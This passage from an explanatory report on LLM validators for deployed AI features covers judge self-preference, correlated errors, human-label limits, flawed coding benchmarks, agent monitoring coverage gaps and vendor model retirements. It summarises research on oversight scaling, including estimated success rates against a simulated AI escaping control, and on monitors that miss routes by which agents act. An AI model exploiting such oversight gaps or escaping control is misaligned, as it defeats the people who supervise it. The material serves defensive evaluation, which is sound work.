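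These results matter less for the retailer's validator than they may seem to, because most concern scores or rankings. A judge that slightly prefers a familiar style may still detect that an answer promises a refund the customer isn't owed. Self-preference is a bigger risk when the rule is vague, such as "the answer must be helpful", because the judge's preferences then have more influence on the verdict.

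### The case for using the same vendor

The main argument for a validator from the same vendor is that checking can be easier than writing. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. A Sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check, because the checker only has to look at each row, column and box. Checking helped less with questions that depended on factual knowledge, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise a wrong version of it.

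The retailer can make its own task easier by giving the validator the returns policy and the order record, so that it can compare texts instead of relying on memory. But the right evidence isn't always enough. When Jin and colleagues replaced the medical image with a similar one, the models kept 66.4% of their wrong acceptances and 70.4% of their right ones, which suggests that many verdicts depended little on details of the image.

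A fresh context is also supposed to help, because the validator isn't continuing from its own earlier answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Moving the draft out of the generator's conversation therefore removes an obstacle to correcting errors.

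However, the models could correct most of those errors. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made and left uncorrected in their own work, but attributed the errors to someone else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Jin and colleagues found the same limit when they hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, it repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer.

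The gain from a fresh context may also be smaller with newer models. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, versus 27.1% for a review in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fresh-session review clearly beat a repeated review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. A separate call is still worthwhile for the retailer, mostly because it lets the code control what the validator reads.

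The evidence is better for asking the model a narrow question. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. The model then described that detail in a fresh context, without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the description into a verdict. This check used the same model with no outside help, and it caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

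The retailer could do something similar by hiding the draft and asking the validator how many days the policy allows for returning an unwanted kettle and which exceptions apply to this order. Code could then compare the answers with the promise in the draft and the purchase date. The validator might still misread the policy, but the draft's confident wording couldn't influence its answers.

The last argument is that a trained safety classifier differs from the generator even when both come from one vendor. This is plausible because the classifier has different training and a much narrower job, but there is little direct evidence for it. Vendors often build classifiers on their general models, and the larger ShieldGemma model's weaker results on responses from its own family show that special training doesn't guarantee an advantage over related models. A classifier may still be a good second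 check within its own categories, such as threats.

### Comparing the arrangements

Adding a review by another vendor's model can catch more errors even if that model isn't a better checker by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. All of them reviewed the same 30 pieces of work, which Opus had apparently written. A single GPT-5.4 review didn't score significantly higher than a single Opus review. But one Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Opus reviews found 42.7%.

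Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not perform significantly differently from the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its independence. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the original model. A weak model from another vendor may therefore be a worse choice than a strong one from the same vendor. These results come from a single author, who discloses that the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output needed to check them. The errors were also planted, so the test couldn't show whether Claude was especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

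The table compares the retailer's options by the failures they are likely to share with the generator.

| Arrangement | Failures it is likely to share | What it may avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new prompt | Gaps in knowledge and habitual misreadings | The pull of the earlier conversation |
| Another model from the vendor | Errors that come from shared training data and methods | Errors peculiar to one model |
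| Another vendor's model | Errors common to most language models | Errors peculiar to one vendor's models |
| Ordinary code | Wrong records, or a rule that the programmer misunderstood | Misreadings of language, if the inputs are already structured |
| A person | An ambiguous policy, or a plausible error that a tired reader overlooks | Many errors common to language models |

Changing only the prompt does little to make models' votes more independent. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models' votes were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes after the instructions were reworded or the order of the options was reversed, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced that to 1.9. People's votes were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent votes on the same kinds of task, but Kohli estimated this by drawing ten human labels at random for each item, which assumes that individual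 people have no lasting habits in common.

In all five arrangements, the check fails if it relies on the same wrong information as the generator. If the search retrieves last month's returns policy, a validator from another vendor will compare the draft with that policy, and so will a member of staff who sees only that page. The retailer can reduce this risk by having its code fetch the current policy for the validator instead of reusing the passages that the search found for the generator. Han also recommends changing the source of evidence or using a tool rather than adding more checks of the same kind. Untrusted text can also influence a validator that reads it, whichever vendor supplies the validator.

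The best arrangement depends on the rule being checked. GOV.UK Chat uses a single model, which mainly checks its own answers for things like personal data and political rhetoric. A model can often detect these in a draft even if it wrote them, so a second call to the same model is reasonable. This works less well for questions such as whether a tax scheme has an income limit, because a model that wrote the wrong answer may well make the same mistake when checking it. For the retailer's refunds, code that compares dates in the order record is more independent than any second model. Another vendor's model makes most sense for the remaining questions of interpretation, if it is about as capable as the first and the errors are serious enough to justify a second contract.

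The retailer can test this choice by running each candidate on the same set of wrong drafts from its own chatbot and counting how many both candidates miss. The set should consist of wrong drafts that people found in a random sample taken before any validator had filtered it. If most of the drafts are instead ones that the current validator blocked, that validator will look almost perfect and any other will look worse. If 1% of drafts are wrong, people have to read about 10,000 to find 100 wrong ones, so a smaller retailer may have to pool several months of audits before it can tell two good validators apart.

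## Does validation keep up as models become more capable?

A validator may catch a smaller share of a generator's errors as the generator becomes more capable. This will happen if the validator's own ability stays the same while the generator makes fewer errors and the ones it still makes are harder to see.

Suppose the retailer upgrades its generator and keeps its old validator, which has a specificity of 98%. The table shows what might happen to 100,000 drafts.

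| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 5,000 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Validator's sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Bad answers caught | 4,500 | 500 |
| Bad answers delivered | 500 | 500 |
| Good answers blocked | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 70% | 20% |

Customers receive 500 bad answers, or 0.5% of all drafts, both before and after the upgrade, but they receive about 3,900 more good answers after it. The validator used to remove 90% of the bad answers and now removes half. It also now blocks about four good answers for every bad one it stops, up from fewer than one for every two.

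The number of bad answers delivered is proportional to the base rate times the miss rate. In this example the base rate falls fivefold and the miss rate rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, so the number stays the same. If sensitivity had fallen only to 80%, customers would have received 200 bad answers. If it had fallen to 20%, they would have received 800, more than before the upgrade.

The retailer couldn't tell these outcomes apart by counting blocks, because most of the blocks would be false alarms in every case.

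### Are the remaining errors harder to see?

Newer models almost certainly make fewer errors on a fixed set of tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. But deployers change the tasks they give models. If the retailer responds to a better model by letting the chatbot handle warranty disputes, the chatbot's base rate of errors may not fall at all.

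In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested the other premise directly. They had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solutions. To compare generators fairly, they measured sensitivity only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

Validators caught a much smaller share of wrong answers as the generator improved. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Some of that drop may be due to correlated errors, because Alibaba makes both Qwen models. However, the pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every validator, including those from other vendors.

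With those two figures, the miss rate rises from 32% to 83%, making it about 2.6 times as high. A deployer that switched generators this way would deliver fewer bad answers only if the new model made less than about 39% as many errors as the old one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of errors stronger models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a validator can detect without solving the problem. A strong model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In the retailer's case, a weak generator might write that the policy allows thirty days and that a kettle bought 47 days ago therefore qualifies. A stronger one might misread "the colour isn't right" as a report of a fault, then apply the rule for faulty goods correctly and cite the right passage.

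Harder problems, by contrast, made validators reject more correct answers, but didn't consistently make wrong answers harder to detect. Validators tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the draft, and their own solution was more often wrong on hard problems. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the validator's own solution. A deployer that buys a better generator and also gives it harder work could therefore see its validator miss more wrong answers and reject more correct ones.

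A stronger validator helped only in some cases. On problems of medium difficulty, validation accuracy rose steadily with the validator's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics, it levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the generator was strong, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the validator made little difference, because both missed most errors.

These models are old by October 2026, and exam problems with one right answer differ from questions about a returns policy that the validator can read. Newer work is consistent with the result but doesn't settle it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checks used in training, finds that models used as checkers tend to err towards accepting answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a model produced 33.6% false positives (wrong solutions accepted) and 16.2% false negatives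 (right solutions rejected). General models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems. One exception is a specialised checker that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones, although researchers had made those wrong solutions by corrupting correct ones.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong answers that automatic tests accepted, and the models that generated answers include some from leading laboratories. According to the paper, its results support no conclusion in either direction about stronger models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The difference between its small model and its larger ones also can't be attributed to capability, because other parts of the experiment changed too. So the premise is well supported for models from 2024 and 2025, but applying it to the newest ones is an extrapolation.

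### When both sides improve

The argument so far keeps the validator fixed, but deployers can upgrade both models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to think about this. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system that is trying to get past it. Each model has an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for its general ability and another for its skill in each role. The overseer's chance of winning is:

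1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score)/400))

The overseer wins the game half the time when its score equals its opponent's, and about 9% of the time when its score is 400 points lower.

In this model, skill in a role is flat below some minimum of general ability, then rises linearly until the task is mastered, where it flattens again. Whether oversight keeps up depends on which side's skill rises faster as general ability grows. When a judge listened to two models argue opposite sides of a question, more capable judges performed better, but debaters gained almost nothing from being more capable. When the overseer had to find faults that another model had hidden in code, the model hiding them gained more from improvement than the overseer did.

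Engels and colleagues then estimated how often "nested" oversight would succeed. In this approach, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and every step has to succeed. When the final system was 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for the debate, 13.5% for a party game with hidden roles, 10.0% for the hidden faults and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape control. The rates were lower still for stronger final systems.

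The shape of the curve is more useful than these percentages, which don't estimate a validator's sensitivity here because the retailer's chatbot isn't designed to defeat its validator. A good model has already mastered some easy checks, such as whether a reply contains a street address, and a better generator won't make the address harder to detect. The concern applies to rules where a more capable validator would still do better, such as whether the chatbot understood an ambiguous complaint.

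### Why better models don't do away with human labels

If sensitivity can fall after an upgrade, the retailer needs human labels to measure it again. Using a model to supply most of the labels would be cheaper. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can save in estimating how often a generator is right.

Their result assumes that every output is either right or wrong, and that people label a random sample of outputs while the judge can label any number. It also assumes that the method of combining the two sets of labels is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average. Finally, it assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the generator is. Under these assumptions, even with the best method, adding the judge helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would,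 so it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose 1,000 of the new generator's 100,000 drafts are bad and the judge also gives 1,000 wrong verdicts. In the best case, the judge flags all 1,000 bad drafts, and its only errors are flags on 1,000 good ones. It correctly passes the other 98,000 drafts, but each flagged draft is as likely to be good as bad.

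The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, a measure of this uncertainty. Before the judge's verdicts, the variance per draft is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Afterwards, only 2% of drafts are uncertain, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average across all drafts is 0.005. The verdicts therefore cut the number of labels needed by about half.

The general proof for judges that give probabilities follows the same idea. Suppose the judge gives each answer a calibrated probability *p* of being right, so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. Once *p* is known, the remaining variance in whether the answer is right is *p*(1 − *p*). The judge places an average probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*) on the wrong verdict, because the answer is right with probability *p*, when the judge has placed 1 − *p* on the wrong verdict, and wrong with probability 1 − *p*,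 when it has placed *p* there. If the judge is no more accurate than the generator, this probability averages at least the generator's error rate, *e*, across all answers, so the average remaining variance is at least *e*/2. The variance at the start was *e*(1 − *e*), which is less than *e*, so more than half of it remains.

A better judge raises the limit on how many labels can be saved. If it makes half as many mistakes as the generator, it can save up to three quarters of them. The largest possible saving equals the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and it shrinks if the generator improves but the judge doesn't. In the example at the start of this section, it falls from 61% of the labels to 9% with the new generator.

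In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, a model judge could cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. High agreement with human labels did not guarantee any reduction, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when bad outputs are rare.

An outdated judge can also mislead a deployer that compares two generators. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on questions with two possible answers, if several models get right everything the judge gets right and some questions it gets wrong, the judge's labels rank the models in reverse order of accuracy. Each additional question a model gets right is one the judge got wrong, so the judge's label counts the model's correct answer as an error.

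The limit applies to estimates of a generator's overall score, so a judge that doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed may still stop individual bad answers. The retailer can also get round the limit by choosing which drafts people read instead of sampling at random, as in the earlier audit that labelled a larger share of blocked answers than of delivered ones. The limit may also not hold if checking is much easier than doing the task, because the judge can then be more accurate than the generator.

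Later methods correct for the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of cases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that, for picking the best few items from a list, correcting a cheap judge cost less than using a leading one at most levels of performance. Only the leading judge found all the best items, at a cost of about $0.42.

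### Coding benchmarks that models outgrew

Validation by ordinary code can also fall behind, as two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show. Programming benchmarks give a model a description of a software fault and run hidden tests on its repair. The tests are deterministic, but people wrote them to check one particular repair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark that the company had helped clean up in 2024. In that earlier review, three experts checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

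The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the fault but gave its function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

These flaws mattered little when models got most problems wrong. By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%, so the leading model was failing about 95 of the 500 problems. The audit found about 82 flawed problems. These may not all be among the 95, but many of the remaining failures probably came from faulty tests. Similarly, as bad drafts become rare, each of the retailer's blocks becomes weaker evidence that the draft was bad.

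OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the published solutions or problem descriptions from memory. This made passing weaker evidence of skill, adding to the problem that failures had become a less reliable sign of error. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro led it to retract that recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests again rejected correct repairs, while others checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. If the estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so the best model, which passes 80.3%, must be passing broken tasks that make up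 at least a tenth of the benchmark.

OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in explaining the models' failures, although it also published evidence that they had seen some of the answers. Upgrading the generator can likewise make a deployer's old rules wrong. Suppose the retailer wrote a check requiring every answer about returns to contain "thirty days". A better chatbot that looks up the order and writes "you have until 14 November" would fail it. The retailer should have people review a sample of blocked answers after each upgrade to see whether the rule is wrong.

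### What helps validators keep up

Validators can use the same advances that improve generators. OpenAI argues that flaws in benchmarks have recently become easier to find because newer models can inspect the tests, repairs and failed attempts in depth. In its audit, the engineers' most common verdict on each task flagged by the first automatic filter was that it had some problem. But the agents were least complete at finding tests that checked too little. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share the agents found.

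Checking factual claims can also be easier than producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to recognise correct statements for longer than the ability to produce the answers.

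GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern when asked about past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When the training data had barely covered a fact, the models could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with a lot of coverage they could do both. A model's memory is therefore most useful for checking facts with moderate coverage. The wrong answers in the test came from the researchers, however, and a model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes.

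Validators are particularly weak on facts that change. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the open models on a new answer, the models stopped producing the old answer but accepted both as correct. If the retailer cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen, a validator relying on what it learned in training could approve a draft that gives either period. Sending the validator the current policy reduces this risk, whichever model wrote the draft.

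Tools help for a similar reason. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, distinguishes judges that give a verdict on whatever they receive from those that carry out explicit checking steps. A validator of the second kind could look up the purchase date and count the days instead of judging whether the reply sounds right. *Maestro Order* (2026), which describes software for coordinating several models, recommends checking against known facts wherever possible and, where only a model can judge, asking for a specific flaw instead of a quality rating. It also recommends continually re-estimating each checker's error rates.

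Some validation tools come with guarantees. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) presents tests for mathematical planning models written by a language model, such as a model for scheduling deliveries. Established theory predicts how the best plan should change when the inputs change, so a planning model that violates those predictions must contain an error. The tests cannot raise a false alarm, but they provably cannot detect some errors. The paper therefore combines them with LLM judges, which can examine the planning models that pass.

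*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are accurate, easy to run and hard to pass with false claims exist only in formal domains such as mathematical proof, program execution and the rules of games. Elsewhere, a judge becomes less reliable when developers optimise a generator to get its approval. A deployer can do this by accident. If the retailer's staff keep rewriting the generator's instructions until the validator blocks fewer drafts, they may be selecting for errors the validator can't detect. They should evaluate each rewrite using human labels on new drafts.

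A deployer could also choose a generator whose errors are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that on fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points among answers that GPT-4o had approved. This comparison leaves out rejected answers, which are a bigger problem with the weaker model. For the retailer, a rejected answer usually means an apology or a call to staff, so the stronger generator is probably still the better choice.

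### Long documents

More capable models also write longer outputs, which makes a single verdict on the whole output less useful. Suppose the retailer's head office uses an AI feature to write a report on the year's returns, and the report contains 200 factual claims. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 87% chance that the report contains at least one error. Blocking every report with an error would block most reports and make the feature useless.

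Checking each claim separately works better, but the errors add up over a whole report. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the validator would catch most of the two or so wrong claims in a typical report. It would also flag about four correct ones, and would still have an 18% chance of missing at least one wrong claim. A list of about six flagged claims is useful to an editor with an hour to spare, but much less useful for deciding automatically whether a report passes.

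Some faults in a long document aren't in any single claim. The report might leave out the product with the most returns, or use one definition of "faulty" on page 3 and another on page 30. The validator would need the sales records to detect the omission, and both pages together to detect the inconsistency. The retailer could have code calculate each figure from the records and insert it, so that the model writes only the commentary.

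### Actions

Agents are AI features that carry out tasks by calling other software. A validator has to check each of an agent's actions before it happens, because a wrong action takes effect immediately, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. The validator also needs the history of the task, because actions that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in combination. For example, changing a delivery address and sending a replacement kettle are both routine, but doing both may send the kettle to a stranger.

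The validator also needs to receive the action. With a chatbot, the retailer's code can send every reply through the validator because replies can reach the customer in only one way. An agent may have many ways to affect other systems. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 kinds of route by which an agent's decision can take effect, and compares eight designs, one with no control and seven with controls in different places.

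A basic gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools, checks one of the 15 routes. Sending all of the agent's tool servers through the gateway raises that to three. Controls built into the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its requests, check five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13, but it detects only low-level events, such as a program opening a file, and can't identify which tool or conversation caused them. It could detect that a program had opened the refunds database, but not that the customer had no right to a refund.

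All designs above the kernel miss the same five routes, even in combination. Most of the existing products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the designs with narrower coverage.

Most of these counts come from analysis, because the experiments ran only four of the 15 routes. The results matched the analysis for those four, though the kernel-level product tested missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, because it didn't monitor every event it could have from its position. The researchers drew up the list of routes themselves, with help from two AI models, so it may be incomplete. The study measured only whether a control examined an action, not whether its verdict was right.

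Coverage limits sensitivity, as the similarity check did in DoorDash's chatbot. If only 60% of an agent's bad actions pass through the validator, even a perfect validator would miss the other 40%, so buying a better model can't solve the problem. Restricting the agent's access can increase coverage. For example, if the retailer's agent has no password for the payment system and can only submit requests to the refund software, every refund it proposes has to pass the date rule.

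## What can the vendor change, withdraw or disclaim?

Because the deployer buys the validator from a vendor, the vendor can replace the model, stop selling it or end the contract. The error rates the deployer measured apply only to the model it tested.

### Names and versions

The retailer's code selects a model by sending an identifier with each call. A dated identifier, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", normally refers to one fixed version, and using it is called pinning. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a newer version, so a deployer that uses an alias may get a different validator without changing its code.

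Pinning a model version works only while the vendor keeps that version running. A developer asked in the OpenAI forum post *Clarification needed* whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would remain available after the dated version was shut down. OpenAI lists both for shutdown on 11 December 2026, so switching to the undated name would not avoid the shutdown.

Some platforms send calls for a retired version to a newer model. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to do this with requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1 December. For a validator, this can be worse than a failed call. If calls fail, a feature that fails closed stops, and staff soon notice. If a different model answers, the code keeps receiving well-formed verdicts, but nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

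Microsoft lets many customers of its Foundry platform choose whether a deployment moves to a new version when Microsoft makes it the default, moves only when the old version retires, or never moves and stops working at retirement. The last setting is the safest for a validator that enforces a security rule, provided someone tracks the retirement date.

### What a new version does to a threshold

Suppose the retailer's validator scores each answer for groundedness from 0 to 1, and the code blocks anything below 0.7. The replacement model separates good answers from bad ones more accurately, but it gives lower scores overall. The table applies invented error rates to 100,000 drafts, of which 1,000 are bad.

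| Validator | Threshold | Bad answers missed | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.7 | 100 | 1,980 |
| New version | 0.7 | 40 | 6,930 |
| New version | 0.6 | 80 | 990 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the new version beats the old one on both measures. But if the retailer leaves the threshold at 0.7, the new version blocks three and a half times as many good answers as before, and staff may conclude that it is worse.

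The vendor can also change the settings around the model. Developers often set a validator's "temperature", which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero so that its verdicts vary less. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company removed this setting from the new version of its programming interface in October 2026, and that a request that includes it now returns an error. If the retailer adopted that version without removing the setting from its code, every check would fail, and a feature that fails closed would block every answer. Other changes are harder to spot because a replacement can drop fields from structured output while error rates stay flat, as news.baeke.info (2026) warns.

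Replacing a withdrawn model can also raise costs. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini with its recommended replacement. The price per million tokens rises from $0.25 to $1.00 for input and from $2.00 to $5.00 for output. A validator's input is much longer than its output, so its total cost rises nearly fourfold, from about $79 to $310 for 100,000 checks with 3,000 input tokens and 20 output tokens each, before any charge for reasoning. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same range, would cost about $31 for the same checks and could be used instead if it is accurate enough.

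### How much notice deployers get

| Platform | Usual minimum notice | What happens to calls at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail |
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models | They fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days for generally available models | They fail or go to a replacement, depending on the deployment |
| AWS Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | They fail |

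Vendors can shorten these periods. Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for most models in the 2024 version of its *Model Deprecations* page. OpenAI gives only three months for specialised variants, may give as little as two weeks for previews, and reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI does not explain on the page why the six-month minimum did not apply. DigitalOcean, which resells access to models, normally gives 14 days.

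Retirement dates also depend on where the deployer buys the model. GOV.UK Chat's transparency record names Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired on its own platforms in June 2026, but Bedrock has its own schedule. Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them and not to rely on an email notice.

Even six months may leave less time for testing than it seems to, because the recommended replacement can change in the meantime. A reply in the forum thread about GPT-5 mini listed GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5. OpenAI later named GPT-6.1 Sol instead, and by 1 December, according to TecAdmin, the recommendation was GPT-6.2 Sol. A deployer that tested the recommended model early would have had to test again or move to a model that was no longer the recommended replacement.

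Microsoft names a retiring model's official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, arguing that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it automatically moved customers on its regional Standard service to GPT-5.1. That model had not previously been available on the service, so these customers could not have tested it there before the move.

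### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

These notice periods do not apply when a government orders a vendor to cut off access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models abruptly for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

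Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed that the finding justified a recall. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after nearly 19 days.

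Customers who bought access through an intermediary lost it too. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers of that service, which passes requests to many vendors' models, that it did not know if or when access would return. The big cloud platforms had also lost the model, and on 30 June Anthropic promised only to restore it there as quickly as possible.

Fable 5 also came back with different safeguards. Anthropic had added a classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This would hardly affect a shop's chatbot, but a company that used Fable 5 to check AI-written code could now receive some verdicts from a model it had never tested as a validator.

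If the retailer had used Fable 5 only as its validator, and blocked any answer it couldn't check, its chatbot would have stopped for those 19 days even though its generator still worked. Within a day or two, somebody would probably have suggested releasing answers unchecked. At the error rates above, that would raise the number of bad answers reaching customers from 100 to 1,000 per 100,000 drafts. The retailer should decide in advance which rules it could relax in an emergency, because people make that decision badly during an outage.

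### OpenAI and Cursor

After SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several vendors, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, proposing a cutoff of 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. It said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, about 11 weeks, and would not supply Cursor with future models.

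OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access. It extended access past the deadline, then announced a new agreement on 2 December, bdnews24 reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The tool, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models under stronger protections on how it can use them and their outputs. Still, Cursor had to plan for losing the models for three months. It was less exposed than many deployers would be, because OpenAI served only 5% of its customers, according to its chief executive in Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

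Another Anthropic model would have covered the loss of Fable 5, but if a vendor ends the contract, the deployer needs a model from someone else or one it runs itself. A deployer expecting a sale or merger should check its contract for a change-of-control clause before the deal closes.

### What the contract leaves to the deployer

Vendors' standard commercial terms generally make the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose, and generally don't warrant that outputs are accurate. The same terms apply to a validator's verdicts, which are also outputs. If the validator approves a refund that nobody is owed, the retailer will usually have no claim against the vendor for either the draft or the approval. Vendors have legal duties of their own, but these don't require them to guarantee each verdict.

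A vendor may also withdraw a model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets AWS change or discontinue any model on Bedrock at any time with notice. Some deployers can pay to keep using a model for longer. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date. For models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a period of extended access, usually at a higher price set by the model's provider.

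### Sending the data a second time

To check the reply about the kettle, the retailer sends the vendor the customer's question and order record again, this time with the draft. If the validator comes from another vendor, a second company receives her data, and the retailer needs to cover that company in its contracts and privacy notice.

Changing the validator can change how long a vendor keeps the data. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and acknowledged that this hurt it with customers. A deployer that had promised its users a shorter period could not simply switch its validator to Fable 5, however accurate the model was.

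The retailer can reduce the problem by sending less data. To check a promise about returns, the validator needs the policy, the product and the purchase date, but not the customer's name or address. Code can run its own checks for personal data, then replace the name and address with placeholders before calling the validator.

If the deployer runs the validator in its own cloud account, the data may go only to a company that already hosts its systems. This depends on who runs the model, which the deployer can't tell from the platform's name alone. Anthropic lists Bedrock as operated by its partner, while Anthropic operates the separate Claude Platform on AWS and the Claude models on Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud offers both partner-operated and Anthropic-operated versions of Claude. Anthropic makes this distinction to explain retirement dates, so the deployer still has to read the data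 terms of the exact product it buys.

Keeping data in one region can also delay testing. Microsoft usually releases new models first on a service that can process requests anywhere in the world, and last on its regional ones. If the deployer runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on servers it controls, no vendor can retire that copy or receive the data. But the deployer has to maintain the servers and pay for them even when few customers are asking questions.

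### Certificates and system cards

Vendors offer several documents as evidence that their services are trustworthy. A system card describes a model and the vendor's tests of its abilities and safety. A SOC 2 report gives an independent auditor's opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a management system for AI, with assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing risks.

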